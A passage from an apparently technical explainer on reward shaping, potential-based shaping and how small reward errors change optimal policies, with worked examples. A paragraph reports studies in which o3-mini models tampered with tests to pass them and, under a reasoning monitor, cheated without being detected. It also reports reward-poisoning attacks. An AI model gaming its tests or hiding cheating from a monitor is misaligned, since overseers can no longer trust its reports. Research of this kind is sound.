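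Potential shaping prevents this by charging the agent for giving up progress. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, for instance a higher number nearer the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the potential, the transition probabilities and the original reward. The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

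[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, everything has cancelled except

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues. The extra rewards therefore sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses this same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

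The argument holds from any state, including after a fixed first action, so the optimal Q-value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s). The differences between these Q-values do not change, so the action gap in each state stays the same.

In the two-state example, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5. Staying in A earns no extra reward. Going to B earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 extra. Every later step in B earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 extra, which reduces the reward there from 1.1 to 0.6. State B is now worth 6 instead of 11, so going is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.9, as before. Staying is still worth 10, so the agent should still stay.

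A bare bonus of 4.5 for going, without the later deductions, raises the value of going to 14.4, so the agent should go.

The formula has to use the agent's own discount factor. If a designer leaves γ out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the agent gets 5 extra for going and no deductions in B. Going is then worth 14.9, so the agent goes when it should stay. A wrong γ can cause the opposite mistake. At γ = 0.95, going is worth 20.9 and staying is worth 20, so the agent should go. If the shaping formula still uses 0.9, the deductions in B outweigh the bonus by 5, which lowers the value of going to 15.9.

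Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping when the process never ends. If every state has the same potential c, shaping adds γc − c to the reward at each step. At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is therefore the same as giving every state a potential of −10.

The potential is always bounded if there are finitely many states. With infinitely many it may not be, and then the proof can fail. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes a process whose states are the integers and in which every move leads further from zero. Any reward on this process can be written as potential shaping. For instance, a bonus of 1 for each step to the right and none to the left comes from a potential whose value at the n-th state on the right grows roughly like 1/γⁿ. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) then doesn't shrink to zero, and at γ = 0.9 the bonus adds 10 to the return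 for going right.

### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward other than potential shaping changes the optimal policies in some MDP. Potential shaping is therefore the only kind of added reward that is certain to preserve the optimal policies when the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the original reward.

A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can still leave the best policy the same in a particular MDP. In the two-state example, a bonus of 0.05 for going raises its value to 9.95, which is below the 10 for staying. No potential produces this bonus, because leaving the rewards for staying and for B unchanged requires Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 0. The bonus is safe only because it is smaller than the action gap of 0.1. If the reward in B were 1.108 instead of 1.1, the bonus would raise the value of going from 9.972 to 10.022, making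 it better than staying.

Jenner and colleagues show where potentials come from. Suppose that, for every state s, an added reward F has the same discounted total along every infinite path from s, and write −Φ(s) for that total. Splitting a path into its first step and the rest gives −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). Therefore F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

Suppose instead that the agent can choose between two paths from the same state, that F has a different total along each, and that the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal before the designer adds F, but afterwards some policies are better than others.

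The 1999 proof allowed for worlds in which any action could lead from any state to any other, but a designer usually knows more than that. In a grid world, for example, the designer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues prove that even with such partial knowledge, potential shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to leave the best policy the same, provided the transitions the designer considers possible meet one condition. If a state might lead to two different next states, there must be two different actions, one that might lead to each. The designer then can't rule out a world in which the agent can choose between those next states and the choice matters.

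### Keeping the whole order of policies

Two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2023) show this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a finite MDP in which the agent can reach every state.

The list is so short because the expected return is linear on the polytope of occupancy measures. Two linear functions order all the points of the polytope the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The positive multiple comes from scaling the reward, and the constant must come from adding a reward vector that gives every policy the same return.

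The balance conditions, one for each state, give all such vectors. When every state is reachable, any linear equation that all occupancy measures satisfy is a combination of these conditions. If we multiply the condition for each state s by −Φ(s) and add the results, the coefficient of η(s, a) is γ times the average potential of the next state, minus Φ(s). This is the average shaping reward for taking a in s. Rewards with the same averages can still depend differently on the next state, and redistribution accounts for that difference.

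Sharing the same optimal policies is a weaker requirement than ranking all policies in the same order. The two-state example needs another action to show this, because any reward that makes staying better than going also ranks all mixtures of the two in the same order. Suppose A has a third action, "rest", which gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps the agent in A. Always staying is worth 10, going at once is worth 9.9 and always resting is worth 5. If the reward for resting rises to 0.995, always resting is worth 9.95, which is better than going but still worse than staying.

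The order of the other policies matters when an agent doesn't find the best one. An agent that overlooks "stay" would choose "go" under the first reward and "rest" under the second. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole order may be prudent, because practical learning algorithms often can't guarantee an optimal policy.

They also describe every change that preserves the set of optimal policies in a given MDP. Each such change amounts to choosing any new value Ψ(s) for each state, then setting the rewards so that, for each action, the average reward plus γ times the average Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) if the action was optimal before, and is less than Ψ(s) if it was not. Ψ then satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is the new optimal value function, and the same actions remain optimal.

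One such reward gives 1 for every action that was optimal and 0 for every other action. At γ = 0.9, every state has an optimal value of 10, and a single mistake reduces the return from that state by exactly 1, however serious it was under the original reward. A designer must already know the best policy to write this reward, but not to use potential shaping.

### Terminal states and time limits

The proof for potential shaping assumes that the run continues forever. If an episode stops after N steps, the extra rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent's actions can affect both N and the final state s_N. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the term γᴺΦ(s_N) changes which choice is best.

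The agent starts in a state with potential 0 and chooses between two goals, both of which end the episode. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the return is 1,000γ for the first goal and 100 + 10γ for the second. The optimal policy under the shaped reward therefore chooses the first goal, which has the lower original reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 for the first goal and 109 for the second.

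Setting the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode fixes this, and the goals are again worth 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move, but then the potential of the second-to-last state no longer cancels, so the same problem arises one step earlier.

The same condition applies when an episode stops at a time limit. The final state may be one that the agent passes through in other episodes. Its potential must count as zero when the episode stops there, but it can keep its usual value when the episode continues. A constant shift violates this condition because it requires the same non-zero potential in every state, including the last one. It can therefore change the best policy when episodes vary in length.

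Grześ also considers games in which several agents learn at once. The aim there is to preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A non-zero potential at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium.

### Potentials that depend on time or action

A designer may want to revise the potential during learning, for example as better estimates of the state values become available. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the extra reward at time t is

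γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential when the agent leaves s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. The potential added when the agent arrives in a state must equal the potential subtracted when it leaves. The terms of the sum then cancel as before, provided the potentials stay bounded and any final state has potential zero.

In the two-state example, suppose Φ(B) is 5 when the agent arrives in B and the designer then lowers it to 0. Under the correct formula, the agent gains 4.5 for moving to B and loses 5 on its next step, which is also 4.5 after discounting. If the program uses the new potential for both terms of the formula on that next step, the agent loses nothing and keeps the 4.5.

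Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that agents that store and reuse old experience can easily make a similar mistake. If a program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential gives valid shaping at that moment, but the rewards change again with the next revision. The 2012 theorem doesn't cover how well an agent learns from rewards that keep changing in this way.

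If the potential depends on something other than the state and the time, such as the agent's own value estimates, Bahrpeyma argues that the theorem applies only to an enlarged process whose state includes that information. A policy that is optimal in the enlarged process may not be optimal in the original MDP. Lidayan and colleagues, whose 2025 work Bahrpeyma reviews, define potentials on the agent's whole history and prove a weaker guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the potential is bounded and only rises during training, the policy that is best under shaping eventually comes within any given positive margin of the best original return.

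In 2003, Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed potentials that also depend on the action. The extra reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The potentials still cancel in the sum, but each Q-value falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. If Φ(A, stay) = 1 and the other potentials are zero, the Q-value is 9 for staying and 9.9 for going, so an agent that doesn't make this correction will go.

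A 2015 method combined both ideas to turn arbitrary advice into a potential that the agent learns during training. Its inventors claimed that the correction was unnecessary if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The Q-values are off by the current potential, not the initial one, so the claim holds only for the first action of a run.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. An agent using the 2015 method failed to learn the shortest route, even with more exploration, but an agent using the corrected version learned it. When the advice was good, however, the agent using the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The researchers therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice only to influence the choice of actions, with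 that influence fading to zero.

### Bonuses that no potential can produce

Bonuses for exploring often depend on everything the agent has seen during training, so a potential defined only on states can't express them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into a form that preserves the optimal policies in episodic tasks. The simplest version gives the agent its bonuses as usual and subtracts them all from its reward on the last step. The method requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. A more general version spreads the subtractions over the episode and covers every kind of potential shaping that preserves the optimal policies.

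Subtracting the bonuses at the end becomes impractical in long episodes, because the deduction must grow to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this method, with one run each, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and rare rewards, and neither agent ever scored a point.

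Their alternative, ADOPS, doesn't require a potential. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, or would break a tie between equally good actions. With exact values in the two-state example, it would not change a bonus of 0.05 for going, but it would cut a bonus of 4.5 to just under 0.1. Going would then be worth slightly less than 10, so staying would remain the best choice.

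ADOPS is compatible with the 1999 converse because it uses information about the particular MDP, namely its action values. In practice the agent can only estimate these values under its current policy. The proof assumes that the estimates converge and that learning doesn't end at an unstable policy. A policy is unstable if another policy, which differs from it only in the action for a single state, does better however the agent mixes the two.

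On Montezuma's Revenge, every version of ADOPS that Forbes and colleagues tested scored higher on average than an agent with the unmodified exploration bonus. The clearest improvement came from a version that phased in the corrections as the value estimates became more accurate. With 20 runs per method, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the methods were equally good.

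## How values and best policies respond to small reward changes

A sensor may read slightly high, a designer may round a number, or a fitted reward may be a little off in every state. Most errors in a reward function are like these, rather than shifts, redistributions or potential shaping. Even small errors can change which policy is best, and may change the agent's behavior completely. But if no single reward changes by much, neither the values nor the amount the agent loses can change by much.

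### How far the values can move

Take two reward functions on the same process, R and R̂, that differ by at most ε for every state and action. Let D be the largest difference between their optimal Q-values, and subtract one Bellman optimality equation from the other. In the proof that Q-learning converges, the immediate rewards cancelled. Here they differ by up to ε, while the rest still differs by at most γD. So

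D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

If each reward changes by at most ε, each Q-value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this standard dynamic programming result. The bound is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. No smaller bound holds in general, because adding ε to every reward raises every Q-value by exactly ε/(1 − γ).

In the two-state example, the faulty sensor that recorded 1.12 for B instead of 1.10 gives ε = 0.02, so no Q-value can change by more than 0.2. The value of B rises by exactly 0.2, the value of going by 0.18, and the value of staying by 0.07.

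### How much the agent can lose

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the proxy, with J and Ĵ for the expected returns under each. For any fixed policy, the two returns differ by the dot product of its occupancy measure with R̂ − R. The entries of the occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the returns differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). If π∗ is the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the proxy, then

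J(π∗) ≤ Ĵ(π∗) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher value than π̂ under the proxy reward, and the other two steps replace one reward with the other. The regret of π̂ is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

With 1.12 in place of 1.10, the bound is 0.4, but the agent's regret is only 0.1. The bound is loose here because it allows for an error of 0.02 at every step, both against the best policy and in favour of the chosen one. The actual error affects only B and only favours going.

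Reward errors can cause the full loss that the bound allows. For example, the agent might have to choose between staying in A for a reward of 1 and resting there for 0.96, with no option of going. If the proxy is 0.02 too low for staying and 0.02 too high for resting, both actions appear to give 0.98. An agent that breaks the tie by resting loses 0.04 at every step, for a total discounted loss of 0.4.

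A bound derived from the Q-values would be ten times weaker. The Q-values are off by up to 0.2, and a policy that is greedy with respect to a table with errors of that size can lose up to 4 in value. This weaker bound allows for any pattern of errors in the table. Errors from a changed reward are more constrained, because the altered Q-values are exact for a process whose reward is only slightly different.

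If the agent is judged by its average reward per step rather than its discounted return, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. Changing every reward by at most ε changes a policy's long-run average by at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε per step. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, prove a lemma that also covers errors in the transition probabilities, for policies whose average doesn't depend on where they start. Their bound adds the reward error without scaling it, but multiplies the transition error by half the difference in total reward over time between the best and worst starting states, which can be large.

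### Which errors matter

The bound treats all states alike, but an error in a state that neither policy visits can't affect the regret. Langlois, in the blog post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018), splits the regret to separate the errors that count from those that don't:

J(π∗) − J(π̂) = [J(π∗) − Ĵ(π∗)] + [Ĵ(π∗) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underestimates the good policy. The second is the good policy's lead over π̂ under the proxy, which is never positive if π̂ is optimal for the proxy. The third is the amount by which the proxy overestimates π̂. If none of them exceeds ε, the regret is at most 3ε, or 2ε when π̂ is exactly optimal for the proxy. Here ε bounds the error in a policy's whole return, or in its average reward. With 1.12 for B, the brackets are 0, −0.08 and 0.18, which sum to the regret of 0.1.

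So regret stays small if the proxy is not much too low where the good policy goes, or much too high where the proxy's own policy goes. Errors in the other direction do no harm. For example, if the proxy gives −100 for B instead of 1.1, the agent stays and has no regret, although the bound for errors of that size allows a regret of up to 2,022.

Langlois concludes that, without further information, it is better to underestimate rewards than to overestimate them. However, the rewards in the states that the good policy visits must not be underestimated too much. If the proxy gives 0.98 for staying and is correct about everything else, staying is worth 9.8 and the agent goes instead.

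The requirement on π̂ is easier to check than the one on π∗, because a designer can watch where π̂ goes but usually doesn't know where π∗ would go. The argument still works if π∗ is replaced by any other policy, such as a human expert's, and it then limits how much worse than the expert the agent can be. Langlois sketches a procedure based on this. It fits a reward that isn't too low on the expert's recorded behaviour, finds the best policy for that reward, lowers the reward wherever that policy goes and the expert doesn't, and repeats. Langlois calls the proposal very flawed and offers it only as an illustration.

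An error about which state is valuable is worse than an error about how valuable it is. In Langlois's example, the states are points on a line, and the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else. A proxy that moves the whole reward to the point 0.999 looks nearly right, but the agent goes to the wrong point and gets no true reward. A proxy that gives 0.999 at the point 1, 0.001 at the point 0.999 and −10 at the point 2 still leads the agent to the right point.

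The main objection to such bounds is to their premise that the error is uniformly small. A comment on the post, which another commenter attributes to the researcher Abram Demski, calls this very unrealistic. It is more plausible that the error is small on average over the plans people would think of, but very large in a few cases, such as those where the agent can fool the proxy completely. A policy that maximises the proxy may lead to exactly those cases. The other commenter adds in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* that the result assumes a correct model of the world and that nobody is trying to exploit the proxy.

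Langlois's version partly answers this objection, since it tolerates huge errors in the harmless direction. But it still requires that the proxy not be too high wherever π̂ goes, and optimisation draws π̂ towards the places where the proxy is too high. If an agent nearly always stays, its records contain few steps in B, so a reward fitted to them can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about B. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues call low error on the data with high regret an error-regret mismatch. They attribute it mainly to the fact that optimising a policy changes which states the agent visits.

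### Why the best policy jumps

If the reward in B is r and the other rewards are fixed, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 9r. The best return is the larger of the two, which is 10 for r up to 10/9 (about 1.111) and 9r above that. It is continuous in r, with a kink at r = 10/9.

The optimal policy does change abruptly there. At r = 1.111 the agent should stay forever, and at r = 1.112 it should go at once. No reward function for this process makes a policy between these two uniquely optimal.

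In any finite MDP, the best return is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the reward, one for each corner of the polytope of occupancy measures. It therefore varies continuously with the reward, but the best policy can jump. As the reward vector turns, one corner remains best until another gives the same return, and every point on the edge between them is then equally good. If the vector turns further, the other corner becomes best, and it may be far from the first. The size of the reward change needed to switch policies depends on the action gaps.

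When a small reward change switches the optimal policy from one policy to another, both policies have the same return at the reward where the switch happens. The optimal value can therefore be continuous in the reward even though the optimal policy is not. Choosing the wrong one of these two policies loses return only when the true reward is away from the switching point, and the loss grows with that distance.

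### Ties

Xu traces how a reward change in a wide class of MDPs affects the Q-values, then the set of best actions in each state, and finally the policy chosen from that set.

The set of best actions is upper hemicontinuous in the reward. That is, if a sequence of reward functions converges to R and an action is best under every one of them, it is also best under R. So in a finite MDP, a small enough change can't make a suboptimal action best. But a small change can remove an action from the set. Staying and going are both best when r is exactly 10/9, but any increase in r removes staying and any decrease removes going.

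The best policy depends continuously on the reward if every state has a single best action under R and under all reward functions close to it. When the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the best action then shifts gradually as the reward changes. With a finite list of actions, the best action stays the same until another becomes equally good.

Xu proves that when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make any one of them the only best action. The proof raises the Q-value of the favoured action slightly, then solves the Bellman equation for the rewards that produce the new Q-values. In the two-state example with r = 10/9, both actions in A are worth 10. For going to be worth 10.001 while staying is still worth 10, the reward for going must rise from 0 to 0.001 and the reward for staying must fall from 1 to 0.9991.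 In general, no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ) times the increase in the Q-value.

Choosing uniformly at random among tied optimal actions doesn't remove the jump in the policy. Each of m tied actions has probability 1/m until a small reward change makes one of them the best, and that action then has probability 1. The total variation distance between the old and new policies in that state (half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities) is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

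Exact ties between best actions are rare if rewards are arbitrary numbers. Boone and Gaujal study processes in which the agent maximizes its average reward over time and can get from any state to any other. They prove that the set of best actions stays the same under every sufficiently small reward change if and only if each state has only one best action. They also show that adding independent Gaussian noise to every reward makes the best action in each state unique with probability 1. A tie requires the rewards to satisfy one of finitely many linear equations, and the noisy rewards satisfy any given one with probability 0.

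This is less reassuring than it sounds, since the winning margin can be minute. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) restates a theorem from 2020 about adding an independent random amount between 0 and ξ to every reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy is then unique, and every other action in a state is worse by at least

ξδ(1 − γ) / (3|S||A|²)

For 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ξ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed margin is about 0.00000005. The noise does little harm, because the resulting policy loses at most ξ/(1 − γ), or 0.1. But another error about as large as the noise could easily lead to a different policy.

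Designers also create ties on purpose. For example, without discounting, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one makes every route to a correct answer equally good.

### Xu's account of language models

Xu is mainly interested in language models trained by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences or a rule such as a test of the final answer. Xu argues that it hardly matters which of several winning moves a chess or Go program plays, but a language model's users read the text it produces, so a jump between two equally rewarded writing styles matters to them.

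This also explains why the regret bound gives little assurance. The bound is small only if the training reward is close to the true reward everywhere, and two proxies that are close to each other can both be far from the true reward. Suppose the true reward in B is 0, while one proxy gives 1.111 and another gives 1.112. An agent trained on the first proxy has no regret, but an agent trained on the second has a regret of 10.

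Xu uses the theory to explain several published results. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to write code with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. They tampered with the tests more and more, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80 per cent. With a grader that penalised tampering, they did not learn to cheat. In a related experiment, researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor detected signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model passed tests honestly more often than before, but when it cheated, the monitor almost never detected it.

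In other cases, part of the reward is missing. After training on mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 28.4 per cent of problems correctly, up from 13.6 per cent, but the share of its answers that met all the user's instructions, for instance on length or format, fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. In a study of training on human feedback, evaluators' estimate of the model's performance rose by 9.4 points while its true performance fell by 1.8.

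Suppose the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. Xu proves that a best policy for the training reward is not the best one for the true reward if it ever reaches a state where another action is equally good under the training reward and better for the missing part. Xu calls this the "clever slacker" problem and proposes small extra rewards as tie-breakers.

These cases are good evidence that an incomplete reward produces bad behaviour, but it could do so even if the best policy varied smoothly with the reward. They would show a cliff only if the change in reward were small, and Xu concedes that the size of the monitoring penalty is unknown. Xu's example of a successful tie-breaker is a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which an answer misses a requested length. An answer that is 1,000 tokens off loses 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct, which is far more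 than a tie-breaker needs.

### Xu's perturbation experiments

Xu also ran an experiment with deliberate changes, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Xu trained it on general prompts and on prompts about safety and human values, with a separate reward model for each of the three kinds. Xu made one pass through the data and sampled eight answers per prompt.

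Model-1 and Model-2 used the same prompts in the same proportions and differed only in what Xu describes as a slight modification to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports large differences between Model-1 and each of the other two models on safety and human-value benchmarks from outside the training data.

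This is a weak test of the theory, although Xu presents it as strong evidence. Without knowing the size of the change to the safety reward model, nobody can calculate how far the values could have moved. Comparing two reward functions also can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope. That would take a series of models trained on gradually increasing changes.

Chance is another possible explanation. Xu notes elsewhere that noise in training makes results vary from run to run, but doesn't report how much two models trained on the same rewards and data differ. A second software framework gave comparable final performance, which is somewhat reassuring.

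The comparison with Model-3 removed prompts but kept the reward models the same, so it does not test the effect of a reward change. Xu's theory for several reward models assumes that the agent in effect optimises a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on the text but not on the rewards. Changing each reward model by at most ε then changes the average by at most ε, so the earlier results still apply. Removing prompts could alter the weights, which are fixed in the theory.

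The theory also predicts that Model-2 will score nearly as well as Model-1 on Model-1's own rewards, even if the two models behave very differently. The benchmarks don't measure this. Xu acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that the theory has not yet been systematically validated by experiments.

### Smoothing the policy with an entropy bonus

Entropy regularisation removes the jumps by paying the agent to keep its choices random. At each step the agent receives its usual reward plus α times the entropy of its policy in that state,

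H = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The number α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. In the Bellman equation, the bonus replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth approximation, α log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α). Every process then has exactly one best policy, a softmax of the new Q-values:

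π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b in s. Tied actions get equal probabilities, and an action that is slightly better gets a slightly higher one.

Xu proves that this policy is Lipschitz in the reward, which means that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, the total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state is at most

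ε / (2α(1 − γ))

The proof has two parts. First, the smooth maximum, like the ordinary one, can't differ between two tables by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries, so the new Q-values still move by at most ε/(1 − γ). Second, if no Q-value in a state moves by more than d, the softmax probabilities move by at most d/(2α). With two actions, for example, the probability p of one action depends on the difference between the Q-values, with a slope of p(1 − p)/α, which is at most 1/(4α). That difference can change by at most 2d, so p changes by at most d/(2α).

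Entropy regularisation lowers the return because the agent sometimes deliberately takes worse actions. Xu describes this loss only in words, but it is easy to bound. With the bonus included, the regularised policy does at least as well as π∗, so its ordinary return falls short by at most the total bonus it collects. Since the entropy is never more than log |A|, the shortfall is at most α log |A|/(1 − γ). Halving α halves this bound but doubles the bound on how fast the policy can change.

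In the two-state example, the agent now has some chance of going at each step in A. The table gives that chance and the regret when the true reward in B is 1.10, both for agents trained on the correct reward and for agents trained on 1.12.

| α | Chance of going, trained on 1.10 | Chance of going, trained on 1.12 | Regret, trained on 1.10 | Regret, trained on 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.100 |
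| 0.01 | 0.005% | 57% | 0.00005 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 21% | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 0.065 | 0.067 |

At α = 1, the wrong reward makes almost no difference, but even with the right reward the agent loses about two thirds of what it would lose by always going. At α = 0.01, it loses almost nothing with the right reward, but the error of 0.02 still changes its choice probabilities by 57 percentage points. The bonus also gives the agent a reason to stay in A, because B offers no choice and therefore no bonus. An agent with a high temperature therefore mostly stays in A even when it trains on 1.12.

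Developers of language models more often penalise the model for departing from the model they started with, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy is then the starting model's probability for each action, multiplied by exp(Q/β) and rescaled, where β is the weight of the penalty. This policy is Lipschitz by the same argument, with β in place of α. Xu's own experiments used a KL penalty with β = 0.001. If the penalty is treated as part of the return, the best policy in those experiments could not strictly jump, but the bound on its rate of change was 500/(1 − γ), which allows something very close to a jump.

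A policy can respond smoothly to changes in the reward even when the reward is wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the KL penalty can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively likely. Some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful.

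## How precisely a reward must be specified

A reward error changes the best policy only if it closes an action gap, so the gaps determine how accurate a reward has to be. If no reward is off by more than ε, no Q-value moves by more than ε/(1 − γ). Moves of less than half the action gap leave the best action in front, so it stays best in every state if

ε < (1 − γ)/2 × (smallest action gap)

In the two-state example, the action gap is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.005. No higher threshold would be safe. If the agent gets 0.995 for staying instead of 1, 0.005 for going instead of 0, and 1.105 in B instead of 1.1, then staying is worth 9.95. B is worth 11.05, so going is worth 0.005 + 0.9 × 11.05 = 9.95, the same as staying. Larger errors in the same directions would make going the only best choice.

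The same threshold applies to an agent that is still learning. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study tabular Q-learning with tampered rewards. If every reward is off by less than the threshold, and the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes hold, then with probability 1 the greedy policy eventually becomes the optimal policy for the true rewards and stays optimal. This holds even if an attacker chooses each error after seeing the agent's current Q-table. The table's values may never converge, but they end up close enough to the correct ones that the best action in each state has the highest value.

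Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large action gaps as a defence. Multiplying all rewards by 100 makes the gaps and the threshold 100 times larger. This helps against errors of a fixed size, but not against errors that grow in proportion to the rewards, such as those from rounding to two significant figures.

The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. The smallest gap may be in a state the agent never reaches. The gap also doesn't measure how much of the error the two actions share. Suppose "rest" replaces "go", giving a reward of 0.9 and keeping the agent in A. Resting once and then staying forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, so the action gap is again 0.1. But resting becomes as good as staying only when the errors reach 0.05, ten times the threshold. Both actions lead back to A, so any error in A's future value affects them equally.

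Occupancy measures give the exact size of the reward error needed to erase one policy's lead over another. If every reward can be off by up to ε, the lead can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' occupancy measures. For staying and going, the differences are 10, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The lead is 0.1, so erasing it takes an error of at least 0.1/20 = 0.005. Always staying and always resting also differ by 20 in total, but the lead is 1, so the error must be at least 0.05.

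### The rewards that share a best policy

For any fixed policy π, the values V^π are linear in the reward. The policy is optimal in every state exactly when no single change of action improves on it:

R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

for every state s and every other action a. These are linear inequalities in the rewards. With 20 states and 4 actions there are only 60 of them, far fewer than the number of deterministic policies.

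The reward functions that make a policy π optimal form a convex cone with flat sides. If two reward functions both make π optimal, so does any weighted average of them, and so does any positive multiple of either one.

Write x for the reward for staying, y for going and z for B. Staying is optimal in the two-state example exactly when

10x ≥ y + 9z

If the other two rewards are correct, the same policy remains optimal for any x of at least 0.99, any y up to 0.1, or any z up to about 1.111. The best policy depends only on whether 10x − y − 9z is positive, negative or zero.

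Potential shaping accounts for the other two dimensions, since it can change x, y and z by large amounts without changing 10x − y − 9z. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual ways of describing uncertainty about a reward ignore this. In their example, two actions lead to the same next state and each reward could be anything from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects the choice, so the square of possible rewards can be reduced to a line segment from −1 to 1. They prove that removing the redundant directions doesn't change any policy's worst-case return, provided the potential is zero at the start. In their experiments, agents trained this way lost less performance when the rewards shifted than agents trained with standard robust methods.

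Giving the rewards to more decimal places needn't make planning take more arithmetic steps. Planning with a known reward is a linear programme, and since November 2026 linear programmes can be solved in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the number of digits in the rewards. Huiberts describes this result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

### Asking only about the rewards that matter

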